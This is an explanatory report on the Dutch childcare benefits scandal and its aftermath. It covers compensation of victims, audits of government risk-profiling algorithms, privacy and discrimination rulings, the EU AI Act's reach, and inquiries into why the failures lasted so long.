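Suppose 100 parents say they never got a letter, but the database contains one to each of them. Eighty ignored it, and the other twenty sent their papers, which the tax authority lost. If UHT pays all 100 the flat rate, it spends €2.4 million on people who were not victims. Refusing them all would repeat the "80/20" reasoning of the CAF cases and turn away twenty families whom the government has already wronged.

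Wrongful refusals are a real risk. About a third of all recognised victims had failed UHT's first, quick test, although some of them may be among the people *NRC* was referring to. Others are still contesting a refusal without access to the relevant records. In an interim ruling of 25 November 2026, the Council of State ordered the Benefits Service to provide more information when it refuses money to parents who suspect that its systems wrongly label them "intent or gross negligence" (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie*, 2026).

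Still, this generosity cost taxpayers money and could make genuine victims wait longer. Everyone UHT recognised could then claim debt relief, municipal help and actual damages, so each mistaken recognition could add another family to a queue that was already too long.

The choice made in 2020 is defensible because giving nothing to a parent who lost a home does far more harm than mistakenly paying someone €30,000. It is harder to defend paying the much larger sums for actual damages without checking the letters once officials knew where to find them. DUO also refunds students without proof in each case, but it has no lawful evidence to check them against, whereas the Benefits Service did.

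The government will never reclaim the money, so people who already have a decision can rely on it. Those whose cases are still open face a stricter check than earlier applicants did, because the government now consults the database for new applications, objections and lawsuits. Eerenberg is also exploring whether the government can keep payments from accumulating in the schemes that follow recognition.

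### The state's liability to one parent's children

The government holds that any damages beyond the fixed payment for each child go to the parent on behalf of the whole family. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the Hague District Court ruled that the state was also directly liable to the children of one mother.

Their mother had to repay large sums for 2007 and every year from 2011 to 2017. The tax authority took part of the money from her other benefits, such as those for rent and healthcare. The children argued that the family's money problems still affect their lives. The state replied that it had admitted liability only to the mother and that the children had already received their fixed payment.

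According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the judges agreed with the state that the rules it had broken when it reclaimed the benefit protect the parent who applied for it, not her children. But they found that the state had also breached an unwritten duty of care. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a government must take children's interests into account in decisions that involve them. These children depended on the family's income. The state could foresee that eight years of repayments and deductions would push the family into serious financial trouble, and it had not given enough weight to how this would affect the children.

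Other children cannot simply rely on the judgment, because the court called the case exceptional given the size of the sums, the number of years and the effect on the family. A child whose mother had to repay €2,000 once would have a much weaker claim. The children in the June case lost at an earlier step because they had not shown that the tax authority acted unlawfully towards their mother, whereas in the Hague case this had already been established.

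The court in The Hague has not yet decided how much the children should get. It lacked the information to determine their losses, planned a hearing on the next steps and urged both sides to settle. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about the judgment to the state secretary on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If more children sue successfully, the government will have to work out how to separate their losses from the damages it has already paid their parents.

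### Attempts to redesign the operation

The main redesign came from a committee led by Van Dam, which advised the cabinet in January 2025 to reduce the damages system to two routes with one generous set of fixed amounts. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the cabinet adopted this advice and added the individual calculation for complicated losses. The committee also wanted UHT to give priority to objections about whether someone is a victim, and the ministry to stop reviewing every SGH claim itself, which the ministry did in August 2025. SGH board member Dirk Kiers said in an SGH newsletter that SGH's method cost more than planned, partly because the ministry wanted so many documents.

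Since 1 September 2026, parents in the old committee's queue who have not chosen a route have moved to MijnHerstel by default, though they can still switch to SGH. MijnHerstel saves them a wait of a decade or more, but its calculation is less exact. In October, Inge van Dijk, a Christian Democrat MP, proposed sorting parents into categories so that some could get help sooner. This could work well for simple claims, but someone would first have to examine the files. The Council of State has repeated its appeal to lawmakers, the minister and the Benefits Service to act, because the law contains deadlines that nobody can meet.

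The government is working on a permanent body under the interior minister that would advise on how to compensate people whom the state harms in future scandals. Palmen visited Britain in October 2025 to learn from the compensation schemes for the Post Office, Windrush and infected blood scandals.

There is no overall verdict on the Dutch operation yet. In surveys from the third quarter of 2025, parents gave the full assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their personal case officer 8.2. Parents who had objected to a decision were less satisfied. Most found the staff helpful, but only a minority thought the outcome did justice to their situation. In November 2025, an advisory committee of parents warned that the ministry was launching MijnHerstel too quickly and asked it to start with a small group. The ministry opened it to everyone at once to give parents who did not want SGH's approach an alternative.

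A broad evaluation, supervised by outside academics and the ombudsman of Groningen, will examine whether the measures worked and were worth their cost. Its final report is due at the end of 2027, when the government hopes to have finished paying.

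## Which rules and checks were introduced, and do they work?

The Netherlands now has a public algorithm register, a human rights impact assessment, guidance on risk profiling and a supervisor that coordinates work on algorithms. Public bodies can ignore much of this without a penalty. Privacy and equality law bind them, and auditors keep finding gaps. In November 2026 the AP concluded that the tax authority fell short on ten of the twelve points checked. A state commission called in 2026 for an end to data-driven profiling of citizens. The government is still developing and using profiling tools, and it has kept the commission's discrimination test voluntary.

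| Safeguard | What it asks of a public body | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Publish a description of its algorithms | No general legal duty |
| Data protection impact assessment | Identify privacy risks before processing data | Yes, if the risks are high |
| Human rights impact assessment | Discuss an algorithm's purpose, data and effect on people's rights | No general legal duty |
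| Human rights institute's guidance | Justify a risk profile and test it for discrimination | The guidance doesn't, but the equality law behind it does |
| AP's coordination of supervision | Nothing directly | No, but the AP can impose fines under privacy law |
| Court of Audit's framework | Control the main risks of an algorithm | No, the Court makes recommendations |
| Discrimination test | Examine its own procedures in four group sessions | No |

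### The algorithm register

The government opened the register in December 2022. An entry typically describes an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and what officials do with the result. This information can be very useful to a lawyer or journalist who already suspects a problem, as the police's detailed entry on CAS shows.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how complete the register is, because the ministries had no full list of their algorithms in 2021. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), AI professor Sennay Ghebreab says that registration lags behind, so it is unclear how often and in what ways the government profiles people.

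Some entries are also misleading, such as Amsterdam's on Smart Check and the one on the compensation scheme for parents. Public bodies write the entries themselves, so publication helps outsiders ask questions but is not evidence that an algorithm works as described.

### Impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is an analysis of privacy risks that EU law requires before an organisation starts high-risk processing. Researchers at Utrecht University developed a broader human rights version, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, for the Interior Ministry in 2021. Officials answer questions about why they want an algorithm, what data and rules it uses, how they will act on its results and which fundamental rights it affects.

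An assessment like this could have exposed the weakness of DUO's score at the design stage, since the designers would have had to explain why distance from a student's parents indicated fraud. But the assessment depends on what officials know beforehand, and Smart Check's most serious problems appeared only in the live pilot.

Public bodies do not always complete even the compulsory privacy assessment. In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer tested nine algorithms and found assessments for seven, covering either the algorithm itself or the process that used it. The police had none for CAS, and the agency for identity data had none for software that checks passport photos.

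### What the Court of Audit found in 2022

The Court's framework covers management, data and the model, privacy, and IT security, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. An algorithm passed if the organisation had taken measures against every important risk, and failed if even one high risk remained.

| Result | What the algorithms did |
|---|---|
| Passed | Helped assess medical fitness to drive; matched traffic fines to addresses; sent municipalities signals for checks on welfare |
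| Failed, mainly on IT security | Assessed coronavirus grants; assessed rent benefit; assessed state pension applications |
| Failed on several points | Forecast crime (CAS); searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals; checked passport photos |

The agency that bought the passport photo software could not check whether the algorithm still worked properly, because its contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about it.

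The three passes show that careful use is possible, as the Court says. They are weaker evidence about algorithms that predict who will break a rule, because two of the three systems exchanged data and the third was a decision tree. A pass does not prove that an algorithm's results were fair, and an algorithm could fail without having harmed anyone, for example because too many employees could change it. More worryingly, the Court found that most of the organisations did not check for bias at all, so it could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged certain groups.

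The Court also pointed out that the tax authority needed more people to check applications after it stopped using its risk classification model in 2020.

### "Persoonlijk begeleiden": an algorithm meant to help

The Benefits Service uses an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may struggle to repay childcare benefit. Staff then offer them help, such as correcting an application or arranging a payment plan. The algorithm is a good test of the new safeguards because the service's predecessor caused the childcare benefits affair, and because few people would oppose the algorithm's purpose.

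Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025) reports that the service introduced a predictive model in 2020 but soon paused it because privacy safeguards were missing. The service restarted the model in 2021. An evaluation then showed that staff were also offering help to parents who said they could easily afford the repayment. In 2022 the service replaced the model with a simple search that ranks parents by the number of childcare benefit repayments they still owe and takes account of what they can afford. The search does not make predictions or learn from data.

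The search seems to reach people the service would otherwise miss. Staff estimated that it produced 80% to 90% of their contacts with parents. The rest came from colleagues, childcare centres and other organisations. The service had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and 1,841 had completed the programme by June 2024. Staff had made 1,086 changes to applications by then. The amount to be repaid went down in 536 cases and up in 296.

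Those figures measure activity and don't show whether the parents stayed out of serious debt. The ranking also starts from existing repayments, so it is poorly suited to finding parents who have yet to receive their first large bill. Still, the Court concluded that the algorithm had great added value and that the service could not offer this help without it.

It also found serious faults when it checked 55 risks:

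- The service had no up-to-date DPIA, which breached EU privacy law.
- It did not test for indirect discrimination, so some groups might have been less likely to receive an offer of help.
- It had limited insight into who could access the system, and no formal procedure for changing the algorithm.
- Staff copied parents' data by hand between systems that lacked a secure connection.

The Court was also worried about what happened to the information parents gave. The staff who help parents belong to supervision teams and often also have enforcement tasks. They store notes of their conversations with parents in the main benefits system, where colleagues who handle objections, supervision or fraud can read them. They also record when a parent refuses a correction.

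The Court could not rule out that the programme would lead to a fraud investigation, though it did not report that this had happened. For example, a mother might tell her adviser that her former partner has been staying with her for several months. The adviser explains that this may affect her benefit and makes a note, which a colleague who investigates fraud could later read and open a case. That possibility alone gives parents who remember the childcare benefits affair a good reason to refuse help.

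### The service's reply, and what happened next

The Benefits Service (Dienst Toeslagen) acknowledged to the Court that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use. It had drawn up safeguards for selection tools and a schedule for improving its many algorithms. In a vision paper that parliament received in December 2024, the service wrote that it wanted to avoid repeating past mistakes and regain people's trust.

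The service said it had not put *Persoonlijk begeleiden* at the top of the schedule because the algorithm was there to help people and because it wanted to develop a new predictive one. The first reason is weak, as the Court also thought, because a fraud investigator can use a parent's data whatever the original purpose was. The second might justify postponing an expensive rebuild, but it doesn't justify leaving a system in daily use without a privacy assessment.

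The Court expected the finance minister to bring the risks under better control in 2025. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026), a news agency report based on an article in *de Volkskrant*, said the service was still using the algorithm despite its serious faults and had not entered it in the register. The most recent figures on parents who had received help were still from June 2024.

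Switching the search off would probably leave some parents without help. The service could keep the search running and still register the algorithm, complete the assessment and shield advisers' notes from fraud investigators. The register entry, at least, should not have been difficult to complete in the nineteen months after the Court's report.

### A fraud model with the same gaps

The Court tested a second algorithm for the same 2025 report. The tax authority uses it to find businesses involved in carousel fraud, in which a company charges VAT on goods that it bought tax-free from another EU country and then disappears with the tax. The algorithm scores businesses using their VAT returns and data about their directors. Specialists examine the highest-scoring businesses and may advise a regional office to investigate.

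This model did better in several respects. The tax authority could explain its results, used no more data than necessary and had shown statistically that most of the model's rules helped predict fraud. It treated someone as a suspect only after several different checks had shown that the returns were wrong. In 2022 the model helped it catch six fraudsters and prevent an estimated €522,000 in losses. That is a small part of the roughly €1.5 billion a year that such fraud may cost the Netherlands, but specialists said that without the model they would miss many cases or find them later.

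The authority had paused the algorithm on 20 January 2021 because it broke privacy law, partly because there was no data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Seven days later, the authority accepted the risks and switched the algorithm back on. When the Court reported more than four years later, there was still no DPIA. The authority did not test for indirect discrimination either.

Both algorithms therefore had some of the same faults, although one offers help and the other looks for fraud. The Court classed its findings as "points of attention", which are milder than the "shortcomings" it reports elsewhere. A year later, in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, the Court asked for improvements to another algorithm, which Customs uses for export controls. The Court can embarrass a minister with such findings, but it cannot order anyone to stop using an algorithm.

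### What the supervisors can enforce

The AP has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023. It brings supervisors together, looks for risks that span their fields and publishes regular reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026) lists a report from 5 March that covers the governance of algorithms, systemic risks and the use of AI in recruitment. The coordinating role did not give the AP a general power to ban unfair algorithms. It based its fines for the nationality indicator and FSV on privacy law.

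The privacy watchdog's latest findings on the tax authority suggest that the fines did not solve the underlying problems. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), too many employees had unnecessary access to personal data in some systems, and the tax authority did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. It also could not show that people played a meaningful part in decisions involving algorithms, which weakens the familiar defence that a computer only selects cases and an official decides.

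The tax authority called the conclusions unsatisfactory and said it was looking for improvements it could make faster. It expected to need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere. The AP saw progress but found it slow, and urged the government to invest more.

The human rights institute's guidance requires agencies to justify their risk profiles. The institute cannot enforce it, but courts can apply the same equality law. The 2025 audits found that practice falls short of the guidance. The tax authority had evidence for most of its VAT rules, but neither it nor the Benefits Service had tested whether people of different origins fared differently.

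### Testing for discrimination without ethnic data

Such a test requires information about people's backgrounds that agencies mostly should not have. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 10,000 tax returns for checks, and 200 of those 500 come from a group of 2,000 people with a migration background. The tax authority then checks 10% of that group and only 3.75% of everyone else (300 of 8,000). Without information about people's backgrounds, it can see only that it checks 5% of people overall.

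EU privacy law generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health, with limited exceptions. The rule protects people against the sort of misuse that occurred with FSV, but it also makes discrimination by proxy harder to detect.

The researchers who audited DUO's score got around this with group totals from Statistics Netherlands, while UWV's analysts relied on surnames.

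In 2026 the AP accepted a more direct method for the tax authority. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports on its letter to the Finance Ministry. The tax authority may use sensitive data to look for bias in its automated selection tools and analyse the causes, but only under strict conditions:

- It must already hold the data lawfully.
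- The use must be strictly necessary to prevent discrimination.
- It must give people's fundamental rights extra protection.
- It may not correct a bias by simply adding the protected characteristic to the selection tool as another factor.

Under the last condition, an authority whose tool selects too many people of one origin cannot simply deduct points from everyone of that origin, because it would then be using origin to decide whom to check. The AP also warned that correcting a bias may make a tool less accurate and must not make selection arbitrary.

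The permission is temporary and applies only to the tax authority's current plan for testing its tools. Meanwhile, the authority must look for a permanent solution, possibly including experimental legislation. The AP did not say that other agencies may do the same.

This is a sensible exception, since the alternative is to keep using tools whose effects nobody can measure. But it may not help detect ethnic discrimination, which has caused the most concern. A tax return can reveal someone's religion through a gift to a church or mosque, or their health through medical expenses, but it does not normally state their ethnic origin. The authority may therefore still need group totals from Statistics Netherlands.

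### The call to stop profiling

The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism thinks better testing is not enough. The government established the commission in 2022, after parliament pressed for one in response to the childcare benefits affair. Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, led its work on profiling. Their interim report of 7 May 2026, "Principles for profiling", calls on the government to end its current data-driven profiling and restrict any future use.

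The commission based its case largely on known scandals, including the childcare benefits affair and DUO, and on repeated warnings by the AP and the human rights institute. It also pointed to the "explosive growth" of linked government datasets, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). It argued that politicians treat each scandal as an isolated incident and do not ask whether profiling is an acceptable method. For example, the government concluded that the court ruling on ethnic profiling by the Marechaussee did not affect data-driven profiling more broadly.

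Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam that nobody had convincingly shown that profiling works, and that research had found random sampling at least as effective. He recommended random samples or, where possible, checks on everyone. If the government still wanted to use a profile, it would first have to prove that the profile was effective and did not discriminate.

That burden of proof is reasonable, and several of the systems in these scandals, including DUO's score and CAS, would not have met it. But the claim about random sampling is too broad, since even Rotterdam's model did somewhat better than random selection, according to the city's own figures.

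Random checks are also a poor way to find rare offences. If 100 businesses out of a million were involved in carousel fraud, 1,000 random checks would probably find none of them. The commission's case is strongest for benefits and student grants, where mistakes are more common, random checks are practical and a wrongful accusation can ruin a family.

The commission repeated its advice in its final report on 8 June. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* explains the concern that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce forbidden distinctions. The report made ten recommendations, including stronger equality laws and a discrimination test throughout the public sector. It concluded that the government had not done enough to carry out earlier recommendations and that discrimination was embedded in "laws, rules, systems and working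 methods", according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026).

### The government's answer on the discrimination test

On 19 May, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, had already refused to make the test compulsory, although parliament had adopted a motion calling for all public service providers to use it. According to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026), he said the test was too new, an obligation could weaken its effect, and some organisations already had something similar. About 40 public bodies had used it in the previous six months. The ministry will spend more than €4.3 million between 2026 and 2030 on training, coaches and other ways to encourage its use.

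Heerma's objection to making the test mandatory is reasonable, since officials can complete a mandatory exercise without taking it seriously. But an organisation that sees no problem in its own work is the least likely to take the test voluntarily. As a self-assessment, the test might lead staff to question an instruction about "non-Dutch-sounding" names, but it cannot replace a comparison of which people an algorithm selects.

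The government has not followed the advice to halt profiling either. In June the education ministry was still working on a new risk model for DUO, and the AP's September letter concerned selection tools the tax authority was using. Parliament had also passed the WGS, which broadened the legal basis for sharing data.

### What the EU AI Act adds for benefits

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A public body that uses the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use in an EU database and tell people that it helps make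 decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

That would be a considerable improvement for a welfare recipient in a city like Rotterdam, who would no longer have to learn from a journalist that a model had ranked her. An agency might argue that a model that only chooses whom to check does not assess entitlement. The act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people.

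The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this kind of system, to December 2027 at the latest. A document published by the Staten-Generaal (2026) criticised the Commission for not assessing the impact of its proposals, which it said could seriously affect fundamental rights. Under the act as adopted, systems that public bodies already use when the duties start must comply by 2 August 2030.

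The act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers AI that rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that a Dutch consultation on the ban paid particular attention to discrimination through risk profiling. Whether the ban covers an ordinary fraud score depends on what data the score uses and how the person is treated as a result.

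### Does a simple score count as AI?

All these duties apply only to systems that meet the act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. The act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's 2025 guidance also leaves room to exclude some long-established statistical methods, including certain uses of logistic regression.

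| System | Where its rules came from | Probably AI under the act? |
|---|---|---|
| DUO's risk score | Staff chose the points | No |
| *Persoonlijk begeleiden* since 2022 | Staff wrote a fixed search | No |
| Tax authority's risk classification model | Software calculated the weights from past cases | Yes |
| Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's welfare models | Software learned from past investigations | Yes |
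| CAS and similar statistical formulas | Statistical analysis of past data | Disputed |

DUO's score would therefore probably have fallen outside the act, although it affected far more people than Amsterdam's pilot. Because the act was designed for AI, it leaves a gap for Dutch benefits, where a short list of rules has often caused the harm. An agency could avoid the high-risk duties by replacing a learned model with points that its staff choose. Privacy and equality law would still apply to those points, as it did to DUO's.

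## How do inquiries and researchers explain why the failures lasted so long?

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed people on benefits. Researchers variously emphasise weak oversight by MPs and judges, rigid databases, racism, or the politics of fraud and budget cuts. Each explains part of what happened, but the childcare benefits affair probably lasted so long mainly because officials, ministers and judges kept relying on one another's judgement, so for years nobody who could change the all-or-nothing rule did.

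### The 2024 inquiry

In 2020, the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) established what had happened to the parents. In February 2022, it set up a second committee to find out why. That committee's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), covers fraud policy in benefits and social security from 1990 to early 2021. The committee obtained internal memos and emails from the benefits branch and UWV and questioned witnesses in public. It did not investigate municipalities or other agencies, so its report cannot explain what went wrong at DUO or in Rotterdam.

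The committee traced many of the problems to the design of the benefits system. The cabinet knew beforehand that paying benefits was a poor fit for an organisation that collected money. It chose the tax authority anyway, because the authority could handle huge numbers of cases and had people's income data. Soon after the system started, a million households received only part of their benefit or nothing at all. Officials could not check about eight million payments a month, so they paid quickly and checked later. The computer copied incorrect details from one year to the next, and some parents ended up owing more than €100,000.

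MPs often spotted the flaws in a bill and then voted for it. When parliament debated the 2005 benefits law, for example, an amendment to add a hardship clause never came to a vote.

The Council of State's judges also had warnings. The Rotterdam District Court departed from the all-or-nothing rule several times, and the Council overturned its ruling each time. Lower-court judges also raised the problem at an informal meeting with the Council's judges, but the Council responded only with another ruling that upheld the rule without further explanation. The committee criticised the Council for still refusing to admit that it had been wrong to approve the rule. The Council's 2021 apology was only for changing course too late.

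At the presentation, the committee's chairman, Michiel van Nispen, said the government had acted as "the opponent of the ordinary citizen", according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*.

### What the committee recommended

The committee wanted parliament and the government to:

- let judges test laws against the constitution;
- separate the judicial division from the Council of State, which also advises on new laws;
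- bring government acts such as benefit checks fully under equality law;
- raise the AP's annual budget to at least €100 million;
- give people at least a year to object to a benefit decision, instead of six weeks;
- let agencies decide whether to fine people or reclaim money, instead of obliging them to;
- make sure that agencies never choose all their checks by risk;
- abolish the current benefits system, starting with direct funding for childcare.

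The cabinet then in office left the detailed response to its successor, which gave it on 5 December 2024 in *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*. It is hard to follow what has happened since. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee reminded the government of its promise to report on the recommendations every year. The Ministerie van Financiën's note on that request, *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*, refers to ministers reporting separately through their regular channels.

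The government has made the clearest progress on childcare, which it plans to fund directly from 2029. The other benefits remain in place. In December 2026 the judicial division was still part of the Council of State.

### Weak control by parliament and the courts

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) examines why parliament and the courts did not stop the tax authority sooner. One example is a law against benefit and tax fraud that the cabinet proposed after the Bulgarian fraud of 2013. The state secretary had warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most MPs asked for even stricter ones. The Council of State warned that the law would weaken people's legal position and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Both chambers passed it unanimously, within six months of the debate on the Bulgarian fraud.

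The courts made the problem worse, because every ruling in the tax authority's favour gave it another reason to carry on. Bouwmeester cites the Venice Commission's view that Dutch judges traditionally defer to parliament. This may partly explain their reluctance to rule against the tax authority, but the Council of State later reached a milder result under the same law.

A Norwegian scandal supports the emphasis on legal control. For years, Norway's welfare agency wrongly required people on benefits to stay in the country, which led to at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful fraud convictions. The cause was a conflict between national law and European rules, not an algorithm.

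Bouwmeester's article describes the Dutch fraud policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm, which overstates the scoring model's role. Bouwmeester also largely leaves out what happened inside the tax authority and does not try to fully explain why control was weak. The article is therefore better at explaining why the harm continued than why it began.

### Fraud politics and budget cuts

When Mark Rutte's first cabinet took office, the coalition parties counted on saving €180 million through tougher fraud policy before deciding how to do it. The Tweede Kamer committee found that the figure rested on wrong assumptions. Later, when the benefits branch was about to miss its target of €25 million a year, it put 2,000 more people through intensive checks. It took the staff for these checks from the department that handled objections and appeals, so parents also waited longer for a reply.

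The Fraud Act of 2013, which covers social security benefits such as unemployment benefit, raised the maximum fine from 10% to 100% of the amount wrongly paid. It also treated a culpable failure to report something as fraud, even if the person had not meant to deceive. For instance, someone who did not immediately report all the details after their partner died could have to repay the benefit and pay the maximum fine. Fenger and Simonse (2024), in *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state*, describe the act as the culmination of a focus on fraud that had grown since the 1990s.

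The committee also blamed journalists and MPs for encouraging each other to demand tougher measures. An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) blamed the public as well, predicting another outcry if a thousand people turned out to have wrongly claimed a benefit. The same interviewee said administrative bodies had resisted the hard political line from the outset, but the tax authority itself chose the strict reading of the childcare rules in 2009.

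Political pressure cannot fully explain the failures, because some organisations resisted it. The Social Insurance Bank and several municipalities found ways to treat individual cases differently under the Fraud Act, while UWV, under pressure from the ministry, applied it strictly. In 2014 the highest court for social security, the Central Appeals Tribunal, ruled that fines under the act had to be proportionate. The Council of State did not accept something similar for childcare benefit until 2019. The tribunal did not, however, apply the same test to repayments.

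### Linked databases and the "digital cage"

Administrative exclusion means that people who qualify for a right lose it, or never receive it, because of the way an administration works. Peeters and Widlak apply the idea to the childcare benefits affair in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (2023). They had already studied the Dutch civil registry in *The digital cage* (2018). Nouws and colleagues use "digital cage" for algorithms and information systems so rigid that automation creates its own reality. They follow Peeters and Widlak in seeing wrongful fraud accusations as an unintended consequence.

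If a woman's former partner moves out but stays registered at her address, several agencies that copy the registry may all treat the couple as living together. Even if she convinces one official that he has left, the next update may restore the old record.

There is good evidence of such rigidity in the childcare benefits affair. For instance, the benefits computer could not suspend payments, and mistakes were harder to correct because fraud signals were widely shared.

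But this explanation gives too little weight to deliberate choices. In the CAF 11 case, parents could not reapply from 1 September because of the software, but that does not explain why officials kept quiet about the date that would have worked.

### Racism and contempt for people on benefits

The government admitted institutional racism at the tax authority in 2022. The Jacobin opinion article *The Dutch Government's Benefits Scandal Is Rooted in Stigma Against Welfare Recipients* (2021) attributes the whole affair to racist demonisation of people on welfare. The 2024 inquiry committee partly supported this explanation, finding that public debate about benefit fraud had mainly concerned people with a migration background, and that risk selection more often affected parents with a foreign background, single mothers and the poorest parents.

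Racism is a good explanation for who suffered most. It may also help explain why politicians took so long to listen, though the evidence for that is weaker. It cannot explain the all-or-nothing rule by itself, because parents of Dutch origin also lost their whole childcare allowance over small mistakes.

Contempt for people on benefits might be part of the explanation. The committee said it had not found other kinds of fraud treated so harshly, with such consequences. But it had investigated only benefits and social security, so it could not make this comparison well.

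### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) adds that organisations can exploit the confusion over who is responsible to distance themselves from the harm.

The all-or-nothing rule lasted partly because the tax authority and ministers could both defend it by citing the Council of State's rulings, while MPs depended on ministers for information that was often incomplete.

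According to the 2024 inquiry, the tax authority regularly told judges that parents would get a personal payment plan and so would not have to repay everything, when these parents did not qualify for one. Judges could therefore believe that the outcome was bearable, but the tax authority went on to collect the full amount.

The "many hands" explanation can easily become an excuse. The committee stressed that everything in the affair resulted from what individuals did, failed to do or chose not to see. Sandra Palmen's 2017 memo, which advised compensating the CAF 11 parents, shows that managers had a better option. But the committee focused more on why the affair happened than on who was to blame, so its report does little to divide the responsibility among individuals.

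### Why human review gave little protection

A caseworker can correct a mistaken flag only if she knows what it means and what caused it. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes how this went wrong at the tax authority, where a tick in a file's "1x1" box meant that someone still had to assess the case. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and thought it meant proven fraud, so they believed that people with the tick had no right to a personal payment plan.

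Several departments could also add and change fraud signals in a central database, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it.

Earlier suspicions could also lead to new ones. The tax authority kept people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence on a monitoring list for an average of 4.8 years. Risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, staff also used data from the list to train and test those models.

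When a system flags someone without giving a reason, the check also becomes harsher. Suppose it selects a mother because her childcare hours look too high. A caseworker who knows this can ask for one document, her contract with the childcare centre, while one who doesn't may ask for ten. If an honest parent has a 95% chance of getting each document right, and the chances are independent, her risk of at least one fault is 5% with one document and about 40% with ten. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she could lose the whole benefit over one fault.

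Blaming only the caseworkers would be unfair. Pi and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which front-line staff take the blame for a system they have little control over.

### How officials responded to criticism

*Push and Pushback* examines how people challenge AI systems and how organisations respond. The researchers searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from earlier studies and the news. They found 87 candidates and kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more sources, and resolved them together.

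The study distinguishes six kinds of response. Organisations justified the algorithm in 20 of the 43 cases and avoided scrutiny in 16. In the Dutch childcare case, the researchers recorded only these two, although there are examples of all six.

| Response | Recorded in the study? | Example from the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | No | Officials said the law gave them no choice |
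| Denying or playing down harm | No | In 2017 Eric Wiebes told MPs there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily |
| Restricting ways to challenge | No | The State's lawyers invoked immunity from prosecution |
| Justifying the algorithm | Yes | The finance ministry stressed that nationality alone could never lead to a check |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Yes | The government withheld the most important parts of Palmen's memo |
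| Limited concessions or delay | No | The tax authority first apologised only to CAF 11 parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit |

The researchers may have coded these responses narrowly because their study focused on the algorithm, while several of the responses concerned debt recovery. They also relied on public sources and mostly high-profile cases, so their counts do not show how organisations usually behave.

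The study's comparison between cases is more useful for explaining the delay. Britain dropped its exam-grading algorithm within days in 2020, because the harm was obvious, students knew whom to blame and schools could use teachers' grades instead. By the study's count, the Dutch dispute lasted eight years. At first, each parent saw only their own letters, and it took a lawyer with several clients to show that the tax authority had cut off a whole group.

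### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated more than the Dutch tax authority did. Its computers compared past welfare payments with tax returns and turned apparent overpayments into debts, whereas the Dutch model only selected applications for officials to check. The Australian calculation was faulty, and Bouwmeester puts the number of people wrongly pursued at about 470,000. Victims and a law firm brought a class action in 2019, and a government inquiry later found the scheme neither fair nor legal. According to Reuters, the government settled in 2020, agreeing to pay more than A$720 million for debts it had unlawfully claimed, plus A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Australians won compensation by suing as a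 group. In the Netherlands, the highest court had long sided with the tax authority, and most parents depended on a government scheme that assessed them one by one but paid each recognised victim at least €30,000.
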